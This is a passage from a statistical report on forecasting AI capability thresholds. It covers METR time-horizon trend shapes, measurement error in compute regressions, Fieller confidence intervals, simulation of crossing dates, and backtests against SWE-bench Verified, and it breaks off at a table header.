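Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results from METR's newer suite with a Bayesian model that estimates task difficulty, AI ability and the trend together. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly:

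| Shape | Average date of a one-month horizon | Average date of a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never | None |

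Among the three trend shapes that keep rising, the average forecast dates differ by ten months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. For the 125-year horizon, the intervals from the straight line and the quadratic each exclude the other's average date. A forecaster who picked one shape and reported only its interval would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

Moss also tried a trend in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The data contained almost no information about that date, so the estimate hardly moved from the prior. All the intervals are too narrow because Moss treated the human completion times as exact.

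When Moss added results going back to 2019, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although one commenter had expected the older data to favour the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law. The longer series had a visible kink that a single smooth curve did not match well, but Moss did not fit a line with a break. Forecasters who cannot choose between shapes can give each one a weight and draw crossing dates from all of them.

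#### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the METR data support a coming plateau just as well as exponential growth. They first fitted an S-curve directly to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential trend (27 against 340), but the comparison favours the S-curve because they minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised them in log minutes. In minutes, a 10% error for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the total. A 50% error for an early GPT-4 with a horizon of 5.4 minutes adds only about 7. The S-curve's fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models. Ge and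 colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they had no later data to test either curve on.

Later models provide a test of the S-curve, which reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. On the suite that Ge and colleagues used, METR estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4. These models came out on either side of the June 2025 inflection point, so the curve's ceiling must be about 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite was 289 minutes, but its interval ran from 110 to 1,268, so this model alone does not rule out the ceiling. The simple S-curve has probably failed, however, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 719 minutes on the newer suite, and even the largest correction for noisy task lengths that Barry considered plausible, 60%, leaves 288.

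Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for the capability of the underlying language model by another for reasoning. The language-model curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. They prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the last, grows roughly exponentially until the final one levels off. On this view, the exponential trend lasts only as long as new technologies replace those that have matured.

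This version has hardly been tested. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, and METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Past horizons also can't show whether another advance as important as reasoning will come next, which is the main disagreement. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts on the technology and say continued exponential growth is also plausible.

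### When the scale bends instead of the trend

A steady rise in ability can look like a speed-up if the scale is uneven. For example, this could happen with tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found are almost equally difficult for AI.

Suppose that AI ability rises by one unit a year, and that tasks become 0.5 units harder each time their length doubles. Time horizons then double every six months. If each doubling of length between 2 and 30 minutes instead adds only 0.1 units, the horizon rises from 2 to 30 minutes in just under five months instead of almost two years, and then doubles every six months again. A break test on these horizons could find a speed-up followed by a slowdown, even though ability rose steadily.

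The dates make this a reasonable suspicion for the real data. On METR's newer suite, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about an hour. Frontier models therefore crossed most of the flat stretch at about the time progress seemed to accelerate.

But the flat stretch probably does not explain the speed-up in METR's published horizons. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length, so its curve passes straight through the flat stretch. After rescaling, METR's values were almost identical to Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates of each system's underlying ability, with an R² of 0.996. They matched these estimates more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons. In effect, METR's trend already shows ability on a fairly even scale, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute its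 exponential growth.

A forecaster who switched to the improved horizons and kept fitting a straight line would have this problem. It could also return at longer task lengths because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the relation between length and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those in the current suite. If difficulty flattens again just before the threshold, models will cross it sooner than the trend implies, and if difficulty rises steeply there, they will cross it later.

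The two measures in TasteVal also show that whether a trend breaks can depend on the scale. On the same runs, growth in the compute multiplier speeds up sharply, while the quality of the final result doubles every 14.6 months throughout. Both can be right because scores usually improve slowly towards the end of a run, so a small advantage in the final score can correspond to a large saving in time. Claude Opus 5.5's final results were 14% better than the expert's on average, but its compute multiplier was 2.3. A forecaster should use whichever measure defines the threshold, and should not assume that a break in one measure also appears in the other.

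### Why cutting the sample flattens the slope

After finding a break, a forecaster may want to drop the earlier models and fit only the recent ones. This narrows the range of compute, which makes attenuation worse, as it does with a frontier-only sample.

Suppose that average compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold, and that models released at the same time differ with a standard deviation of 0.44. If releases are evenly spread over a period of Y years, the variance of true compute is

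var(x) = (0.7Y)²/12 + 0.19.

With the compute error of the invented example, 0.61 orders of magnitude, and a true slope of 10, this gives:

| Years covered | Reliability ratio λ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 3.8 |

The true slope is the same in every row, but a forecaster who had ten years of data and kept only the last two would see the estimated slope fall by almost half, and might conclude that a given increase in compute now improves capability less than it used to.

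Compute error can create an apparent break in a trend that hasn't changed. Suppose true compute and release date have a correlation of 0.9 in the original population of the invented example, and a forecaster splits the models at the average release date. The reliability ratio is 0.73 for the whole population but 0.57 within each half, so the fitted slope is 5.7 in both halves, compared with 7.3 for the whole. At a recorded compute of 10^25 FLOP, the later half's line is 6.2 points higher than the earlier half's. With enough models, a Chow test would indicate a clear break, and the forecaster would probably attribute it to better algorithms.

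The gap appears because a recorded value of 10^25 FLOP is more likely to be an overestimate for an early model and an underestimate for a later one, so the later models recorded at that value actually used more compute on average. If the forecaster corrects the slope in each half with that half's own λ, both slopes return to 10 and the gap disappears.

An uncorrected line through only the later half of the models would put the crossing point at 10^28.9 FLOP, compared with 10^28.4 for an uncorrected line through all the models and a true value of 10^27.5. The forecaster should therefore correct for compute error before testing for a break, and recalculate λ after dropping any models. If the evidence suggests that only a has changed, it is better to keep the older models, estimate one slope for the whole period, and let the height of the line differ before and after the break.

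### When compute and date are both inputs

When a regression includes both compute and release date, error in compute shifts part of compute's effect to the date. To calculate how much, let t be the release date in years from the average, and let c be the true yearly gain from algorithms. Suppose that compute follows a trend with some variation around it:

x = 25 + gt + d.

Here g is the yearly growth in log compute, and d is the difference between a model's compute and the average for its date. Only d helps the regression to separate compute from date, so the relevant reliability ratio is

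λ_d = var(d) / (var(d) + var(u)).

For a model with recorded compute w and date t, the expected true compute is 25 + gt + λ_d(w − 25 − gt). Substituting this into y = a + b(x − 25) + ct and collecting terms gives

coefficient on compute = λ_d b

coefficient on date = c + (1 − λ_d)bg.

The regression takes the share 1 − λ_d of compute's effect away from compute and credits it to the date.

In the invented example, a correlation of 0.9 between compute and date means that date explains 81% of the variance in true compute. The remaining variance is 0.19, so λ_d is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.37), or 0.34, compared with 0.73 when compute is the only input. The estimated coefficient on compute is therefore 3.4 points per order of magnitude, while the true value is 10. The example contains no algorithmic progress, so the true c is zero. But if compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the estimated c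 is 0.66 × 10 × 0.7, or 4.6 points a year of apparent algorithmic progress.

The two mistakes cancel as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate. The predicted yearly gain is then

λ_d bg + c + (1 − λ_d)bg = bg + c,

which is correct whatever the size of the compute error. If growth changes to a new rate g′, the prediction is too high by (1 − λ_d)b(g − g′). A negative result means that it is too low.

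| Future growth in log compute per year | True yearly gain | Predicted yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 0.7 (the old trend) | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 0.35 | 3.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 0 | 0 | 4.6 points |

Suppose typical frontier models now score 150 points, 15 below the threshold. On the old trend, they reach it in 2.1 years, as the regression predicts. If compute growth halves, they need 4.3 years, but the regression predicts 2.6. If compute stops growing, they never reach the threshold, but the regression predicts a crossing in just over three years. A test on past data would not reveal these errors, because compute kept to its trend in the past. Forecasts of a compute slowdown, like that of Whitfill and colleagues, depend most on correctly splitting progress between compute and algorithms.

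Ho and colleagues' results show the same trade-off in real data. With the slope from the Llama 2 family, 0.46 units per order of magnitude of compute, they attributed 0.26 units of progress a year to algorithms. With the flatter slope from Llama 3.1, 0.28, they attributed 0.40 units. The frontier's total progress was the same in both calculations, but the implied yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability rose from fourfold to twentyfold.

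In principle, the forecaster can correct the joint regression by subtracting the error variance from the variance in recorded compute left over after accounting for date. In the invented example, however, this leftover variance is only 0.56, and two thirds of it is error. With samples of 20 models, the corrected variance would be negative in about one sample in seven.

It is better to estimate b from single model families, as Ho and colleagues did. Algorithms do not vary within a family, and compute errors are small if the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens. The forecaster then fixes b and uses the remaining models to estimate c. The slope from one developer's family may not apply to the frontier, so the forecaster should repeat the calculation with b at 0.28 and at 0.46, the two ends of the range. If compute stays on its old trend, the two forecasts will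 nearly agree. If compute growth slows, the gap between them shows how much the forecast depends on the unknown split between b and c.

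## From the fitted trend to a compute level and a date

A fitted trend predicts a score from a compute level. A threshold forecast needs the reverse, because the forecaster has already chosen the score and wants to know how much compute would produce it. Statisticians call this inverse prediction. With a corrected slope b,

crossing point = average log compute + (threshold − average score) / b.

In the invented example, this is 25 + (165 − 140)/10, or 27.5. In practice the average score and the slope are both estimates, so the crossing point contains a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that such ratios behave strangely because they grow without limit as the denominator approaches zero. If the estimated slope has a normal distribution, the crossing point has no finite mean or variance, so forecasters should report its median and percentiles.

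### How distance magnifies error in the slope

Let G be the gap between the threshold and the average score, and let D = G/b be the distance to the crossing point in orders of magnitude. If the errors in the slope and the average score are independent, the delta method, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation, gives

variance of crossing point ≈ (var(average score) + D² × var(b)) / b².

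Suppose the slope of 10 has a standard error of 1.5, roughly what 35 models would give in the invented example, and the average score has a standard error of 1. The variance is then (1 + 2.5² × 1.5²)/10², or 0.15, which gives a standard error of 0.39 orders of magnitude. Uncertainty in the slope accounts for 93% of this variance. If the threshold were twice as far away, the standard error would be 0.76.

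The formula measures distance from the average model because the errors in the line's slope and height are nearly independent at that point. Regression software usually reports the height at a log compute of zero, which is 25 orders of magnitude from the average model. The error in that height is almost perfectly correlated with the error in the slope, so a forecaster who uses the reported height must include the covariance between the two.

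Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 10^26.7 to 10^28.3 FLOP. This interval is symmetric on a log scale, but the real uncertainty extends further above the central estimate than below it. If the true slope were 13, the crossing point would be 10^26.9 FLOP, 0.6 orders of magnitude below the central estimate. If the true slope were 7, it would be 10^28.6 FLOP, 1.1 orders of magnitude above.

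### Fieller's interval

Fieller's method avoids the approximation by testing every possible crossing point and keeping those that the data do not reject. At a distance D from the average model, the fitted line has risen by bD. The method keeps D if this rise is close enough to the gap, given the uncertainty of both:

(G − bD)² ≤ 1.96² × (var(average score) + D² × var(b)).

Solving for the two values of D at which both sides are equal gives the ends of the interval:

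D = [bG ± √(b²G² − PQ)] / P,

where P = b² − 1.96² × var(b) and Q = G² − 1.96² × var(average score).

In the invented example, bG is 250, P is 91.4 and Q is 621. The two solutions are 1.9 and 3.6, so the 95% interval runs from about 10^26.9 to 10^28.6 FLOP. It extends 0.6 orders of magnitude below the central estimate and 1.1 above it.

If the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, P is negative and the interval has no upper limit. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) distinguishes bounded intervals from sets that exclude only one stretch of values and sets that exclude nothing. A frontier-only sample can easily produce one of the unbounded sets. In the earlier sample of 20 models from leading developers, the corrected slope of 10 had a standard error of about 6. Those models average 10^26 FLOP of compute and a score of 150. If the average score has a standard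 error of 1, Fieller's method excludes only crossing points between about 10^17.5 and 10^26.7 FLOP. The values below 10^17.5 correspond to negative slopes, which the forecaster can rule out. That leaves a crossing somewhere above 10^26.7 FLOP, with no upper limit.

An unbounded interval is the correct result when the data give little information about the slope. Franz cites a proof that if a method always gives a finite interval, its intervals can contain the true ratio far less often than the stated confidence level. The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap have this problem, and so does using Fieller's method but publishing only when the interval is finite. When the slope is many standard errors from zero, as in the main example, the delta method and bootstrap work well.

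### From compute to a date

Suppose the largest training run so far in the invented example is 10^26.7 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4, the largest known run listed by Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. If that continues, frontier compute will reach 10^27.5 FLOP in (27.5 − 26.7)/0.7, or 1.1 years. The same calculation at the ends of Fieller's interval gives 0.3 and 2.7 years.

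The uncorrected slope of 7.3 gives a central estimate of 2.5 years. Its standard error would also be smaller, about 0.9. The resulting 95% interval for the crossing point would be roughly 10^27.7 to 10^29.6 FLOP, which excludes the true value of 10^27.5.

The compute frontier from which the forecast starts is also uncertain. If someone has already trained a model with twice the assumed compute, the trend crosses the threshold about five months sooner. However, an error that affects all compute figures equally can cancel out. If every figure in the database is 50% too high, the estimated crossing point and the estimated frontier are too high by the same factor, so the date does not change. This requires both estimates to come from the same source, so the error does not cancel if the forecaster fits the trend to a database but takes the frontier from a developer's announcement.

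#### When compute growth varies

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for yearly growth since 2020. The crossing would be 1.3 years away at fourfold growth and 1.0 years away at sixfold. But the interval covers only uncertainty about past growth, and future growth could fall well outside it.

There are several reasons to expect training compute to grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers' compute can grow faster than this while their share of the world's chips increases. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production once they hold most of the chips. Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown 1.4-fold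 a year and will reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that are probably not worthwhile. If training time stopped increasing, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, although developers could compensate by using more chips.

| Growth of frontier compute | Years to 10^26.9 FLOP | Years to 10^27.5 FLOP | Years to 10^28.6 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
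| 3.6-fold a year | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Fivefold for one year, then 2.5-fold | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

A slowdown that starts in a year barely changes the central date but adds more than a year to the upper end of the range. Uncertainty about compute growth therefore matters more for distant thresholds. Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that compute will grow between 2.5-fold and sixfold a year. For a threshold of 165 points, uncertainty about the crossing point contributes a standard deviation of about 0.7 years to the date, and uncertainty about growth contributes about 0.3 years. For a threshold of 190 points, the contributions are 1.3 and 1.1 years.

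These dates assume that algorithms do not improve, as in the invented example. If log compute grows by g a year and better algorithms add c points a year beyond any gains already included in the slope b, the waiting time is the frontier's remaining gap in points divided by (bg + c). The trend at 10^26.7 FLOP is 157 points, which leaves a gap of 8. If c is 3 points a year, the wait falls from 1.1 years to 0.8.

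### The trend, the first model and the first recorded score

The trend describes a typical model at each level of compute. The first model to cross the threshold will probably be better than typical, so it will cross before the trend does.

*Records in stochastic processes* (2012) describes a suitable model of this, the linear drift model. The k-th value in a series is

X_k = Y_k + ck,

where the Y_k are independent draws from one distribution and c is here the rise from one draw to the next. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) traces the model to research on sports records in improving populations, and notes that it also describes record temperatures in a warming climate well.

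Suppose developers in the invented example release ten models a year, evenly spaced, each with as much compute as the frontier allows. The trend rises by seven points a year, so c is 0.7 points per release. No model has crossed the threshold yet, and the forecaster knows the trend exactly.

| Event | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The trend reaches 165 points | 14 months |
| A model's true capability reaches 165 points | 10 months |
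| A model's recorded score reaches 165 points | 9 months |

Real scatter brings the first true crossing forward by almost four months, and score error brings the first recorded crossing forward by about another month. More releases mean more chances for an exceptional model, so with 40 releases a year instead of ten, the first true crossing would come after less than seven months.

A recorded crossing can also be a false alarm. In this example, the first model to record 165 points is truly below the threshold about 40% of the time. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, show how large this effect can be when many systems take a short test. A program that guesses 20 coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right, but among 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does is 18%. They point out that the winner's score will tend to fall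 on a new sample even if nobody has overfitted or reused the test data. A forecaster who cares about true capability can therefore require a second test before counting a crossing.

The calculation treats the models' deviations from the trend as independent. Models from the same developer usually share training methods, so ten releases from three companies offer fewer independent chances to cross the threshold than ten releases from ten companies. Shared score error moves the trend in recorded scores and the first recorded crossing by the same amount, however many models there are.

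### A simulation that carries every error through

The formulas handle one or two errors at a time. To combine them all, the forecaster can simulate the whole calculation:

1. Resample the models at random, with repetition allowed, keeping related models together. This carries the real scatter and the independent score errors of past models into the fit, so the forecaster should not add them to past scores again.
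2. Draw the size of the compute error from its plausible range. Then draw each model's true compute, given both its recorded compute and its score.
3. Draw the shared score errors once for the whole run. If results for individual tasks are available, resample the tasks and use the same set for every model. Otherwise, draw one shift in level and one possible tilt from contamination, and subtract them from all the scores.
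4. Draw a trend shape, such as a straight line, a line with a break or a curve with a ceiling, according to the weight given to each. Refit that shape to the drawn data.
5. Draw a compute path. This includes the current frontier, its growth rate, and the date and size of any slowdown. If algorithms are improving, draw their rate of progress too.
6. Record the compute level and date at which the trend crosses the threshold. If it never crosses, or has not crossed by a fixed final date, record that.
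7. For the first model to cross, simulate future releases and give each one its own real scatter. For the first recorded score, add a new independent score error to each release. Add the shared error from step 3 as well if the same test will decide the question.
8. Repeat the run about 10,000 times.

A forecaster with the full Bayesian model can use its posterior draws in place of the first two steps and the refit. If a chip shortage would slow both training runs and research on algorithms, the two rates drawn in step 5 should fall together in the same simulation run.

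The runs that never cross the threshold matter a lot. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example gives 20% weight to a ceiling below 165 points, and otherwise uses the straight line and fivefold compute growth.

| | Runs with a ceiling discarded | Runs with a ceiling kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trend crosses within 1 year | 39% | 31% |
| Within 2 years | 90% | 72% |
| Within 5 years | almost 100% | 80% |
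| Median wait | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.7 years | none |

Discarding these runs would turn a one-in-five chance of no crossing into near certainty that the trend will cross within five years. An average date has the same defect, since the forecaster can calculate it only from the runs that cross. Runs with a negative slope also belong in the "never" group. The formula can give them a crossing point far below today's compute, and a program that doesn't check the slope might count this as a crossing that has already happened.

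### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast, introduced at the start, shows how much the compute path can matter. Its model begins with

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on compute. F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of ideas, in which progress depends on the compute used for experiments and can become harder as A rises. The growth rate of A then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute.

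Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute keep the same shares of the total. Since both time horizon and total research compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, F must have been a power law over that period, which is a straight line on log scales. If it remains one,

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

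Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because training runs and algorithms both improve more slowly.

The ratio in this equation divides one growth rate by another, each estimated from a trend against calendar time. Because calendar time has no measurement error, random errors in the compute figures do not bias the ratio toward zero, as they would an ordinary slope of capability against compute. An error that grows or shrinks over time would still bias the ratio, and the guesswork in converting OpenAI's spending into FLOP could introduce one.

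OpenAI's spending projections end in 2030, so Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past pace. On this path, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the old trend had continued, and at 50% reliability four years later.

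The slowdown delays the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon because the 80% horizon is shorter and so has further to go when the slowdown begins. If growth halves, a milestone that was one year away on the old trend at that point comes one year late, and one that was five years away comes five years late.

Several assumptions could change the delays:

- **Research labour.** In a version of the model that adds researchers to the inputs for algorithmic progress, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing as it has.
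- **AI doing the research.** The model rules out an acceleration in which AI systems improve algorithms without needing more compute. If that happened, the projected delays would be too long.
- **Diminishing returns.** When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the slight levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.
- **The compute path.** OpenAI's projections date from September 2025. Epoch AI notes that rapid growth in revenue and funding has since let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole, so the slowdown could come later than projected.

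Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. The change from two years to seven supports that caution, since a slight bend in the data affects the date more than the slowdown itself does. The general pattern that a slowdown delays distant thresholds more than near ones is better supported, because it follows from the arithmetic of any such path.

### A projection that resamples only the models

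*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) studies whether AI coding agents will lead organisations to build software they now buy. It projects when METR's time horizon will reach a working week, month and year by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of frontier models' horizons against release date. It doesn't use compute figures. One fit starts in 2023 and another in 2019.

| Horizon at 50% success | Fit since 2023 | Fit since 2019 |
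|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | November 2028 |

To get error bars, Malo and colleagues resampled the models 10,000 times and recorded the 5th and 95th percentiles of the crossing dates. For the working-month threshold, the fit to data since 2023 gives a range of April 2027 to February 2028. They state that these ranges leave out uncertainty from METR's sample of tasks. Their method covers the first step of the simulation recipe above but not the shared errors in the third, because every resampled model keeps its horizon measured on the same tasks.

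METR estimates that this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling, or about 129 days on this trend. The band widens from ten months to about thirteen if the error shifts all horizons together, is independent of the variation between models, and stays within a factor of two 90% of the time. It would widen further if the error affected recent models more than older ones, because that would change the slope.

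The starting year matters more than either source of error. Moving it from 2023 to 2019 delays the working month by 14 months, well outside the published band. A simulation that sampled the trend shape in each run would include this uncertainty. The fit also follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours, where the measurements become unreliable. The rule is sensible, but it removes recent models because their scores are high, which tends to flatten the line and make the projected dates slightly too late.

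The fit to data since 2019 puts a one-month horizon in late 2028, close to the 2029 that Whitfill and colleagues get if compute keeps growing on its old trend. A line fitted to release dates cannot account for the slower compute growth that gives their 2033 date. Malo and colleagues describe their dates as extrapolations of a benchmark trend, not forecasts of when customers will stop buying software.

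## Testing the forecast and reporting it

A forecaster can test a method before its predicted crossing date arrives by running a backtest. This involves choosing a past date, running the whole method on the data available then, and comparing its predictions with the models released afterwards. Repeating this from several dates shows how fast the error grows the further ahead the method predicts, and whether the intervals are wide enough, meaning that about 95% of outcomes fall inside the 95% intervals.

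### Testing across compute and across time

In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen ran an early test by fitting an S-curve to smaller models' scores and using it to predict those of larger models. He used scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large set of varied language tasks, for 36 model sizes spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Predictions of the overall score one order of magnitude of compute ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew with distance. Individual tasks were harder to predict, with errors below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some. Predicting far ahead was also difficult when all the models in the fit scored poorly, because scores can then rise steeply with little warning.

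*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted a model's pass rate from models trained with less compute. On the benchmark it examined, the forecasts were useful only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. Without such models, the fitted parameters became unreliable.

Both studies held out models by size, so they did not test whether the relation between compute and scores changes over time. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fitting curves to one period's models and checking them on the next period's. Each curve estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. Even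 a two-point difference can matter, because at 96% twice as many models exceed the curve as intended. On a set of hard mathematics problems, too many newer models exceeded the curve in the earliest test.

Zhang and colleagues tested only compute levels that both periods covered, so they did not extrapolate to larger training runs. A threshold forecast extrapolates in both compute and time, and testing extrapolation in only one does not show how well extrapolating in both works.

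Random cross-validation is a weaker test than either. The analyst splits the models at random into, say, five groups and predicts each group from the other four. Nearly every hidden model then has both older and newer models in the fit, so the analyst is interpolating. Nguyen and Fithian used five-fold cross-validation to compare how well different success curves describe METR's tasks. They did not use release dates in the fitting, so the result doesn't measure how well a trend in time horizons extrapolates.

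*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested gap-filling by hiding ten scores on each of 23 benchmarks and predicting them from the remaining data. Its 80% intervals contained close to 80% of the hidden scores, and their median width fell from 32 to 23 points as the number of known scores per benchmark rose from five to 20. Those intervals may be good enough for an analyst who wants to save on testing costs, but a forecaster has no reason to expect the same coverage for models two years away.

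### Freezing the data at the past date

A backtest should use the scores and compute estimates as they stood on the date it forecasts from, because both change later. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organization upgraded its version of that coding benchmark in February 2026, with new software for running the models and new token limits. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly. A backtest from January 2026 that uses the new scores relies on information nobody had at the time.

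If a developer discloses a model's compute a year after release, the disclosed figure is more accurate than the estimate forecasters had at the time. Using it in a backtest makes the method look better than it would have been in practice. Later models also affect the scores of earlier ones on a capability index, so the forecaster should refit the index at each past date, using only the models and benchmarks that existed then. If no archived copy of the data survives, the backtest probably understates the error.

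### Why there are so few tests

Zhang and colleagues divided their main dataset into four periods, which gave them three tests, each on three months of new models. More models in each period would not have added tests of the trend, because if progress speeds up, every new model tends to score above the forecast. Ten models outside the interval are therefore closer to one failure than to ten independent failures.

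Non-overlapping tests are especially scarce for long forecasts. With six years of data, the first two needed for fitting, a forecaster can test a two-year forecast only twice without overlap. Even three successes would be weak evidence that a method's intervals are accurate, because a method whose 95% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time has a 34% chance of passing three independent tests.

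### A forecast from February 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting a benchmark score, each starting from either training compute or release date. Two predict the score directly with an S-curve. The other four first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it to a score. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

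They backtested the routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, then predicted the second group from the first, the third from the first two, and the fourth from the first three. At each step they recalculated PC-1 from the data available by then. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route | From compute | From release date |
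|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 worked best. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, release date through Elo, for their forecasts because almost all frontier models had Elo ratings but many lacked benchmark scores. They also warned that the errors are noisy because few of the models were on the frontier.

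They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One was for the best published set-ups, which often include prompts and tools designed for the benchmark. The other was for a simple set-up with a few basic tools.

| Set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Best published | 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple | 54% | about 76% |

The first recorded score comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which also reports a median forecast of 88% among 421 human forecasters. The statistical method and the human forecasters therefore overshot by similar amounts. The error looks smaller when measured in time. *Claude Mythos system card preview* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so the best score passed 87% at most about three months late.

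The second recorded score is for Claude Opus 4.5 in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which gives models only a command line. This comparison is looser because Vals AI's set-up and limits differ from those of Pimpale and colleagues, but those differences alone can't easily explain a 22-point difference between the forecast and the score. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored models' growing use of computation when answering. They predicted a gap of 33 points between the two set-ups, and the actual gap was about five.

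#### What the flawed benchmark does to the result

OpenAI, which published SWE-bench Verified, stopped using it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had serious flaws, such as tests that require a particular function name not given in the problem. Epoch AI had put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10% and doubted that flaws were keeping scores near 80%.

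Vals AI later recorded 97% for Claude Opus 5, so models can pass at least some of the 82 flawed problems. If they could not, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the forecast of 87% could not have come true. Models can sometimes guess what a flawed test requires, or they may have seen the answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

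Solutions that pass the tests may also be less useful than the score suggests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the software projects reviewed passing solutions and would have rejected many of them. So although the forecast missed the recorded score by six points, we don't know by how much, or in which direction, it missed the coding ability the score was supposed to measure.

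### Why the winning route may have the wrong slope

Release date gave the best predictions in the backtest, but it is only a proxy for compute and better algorithms, so the result does not apply if compute growth slows. Compute may also have done worse because of how Pimpale and colleagues chose the frontier. For the compute-based forecasts, they kept a model only if no model with less compute scored higher. A model whose compute is underestimated looks unusually efficient and is more likely to be kept, so the selected models' compute figures tend to be too low.

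Even when two lines both use compute, the one with the true slope can have the larger backtest error. Suppose we backtest the uncorrected line from the invented example, with a slope of 7.3, against the true line, with a slope of 10. The later models' compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude around the average shown. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points, first when the later models' compute figures are as noisy as the earlier ones, then when they are exact.

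| Average compute of later models | Uncorrected line, noisy compute | True line, noisy compute | Uncorrected line, exact compute | True line, exact compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
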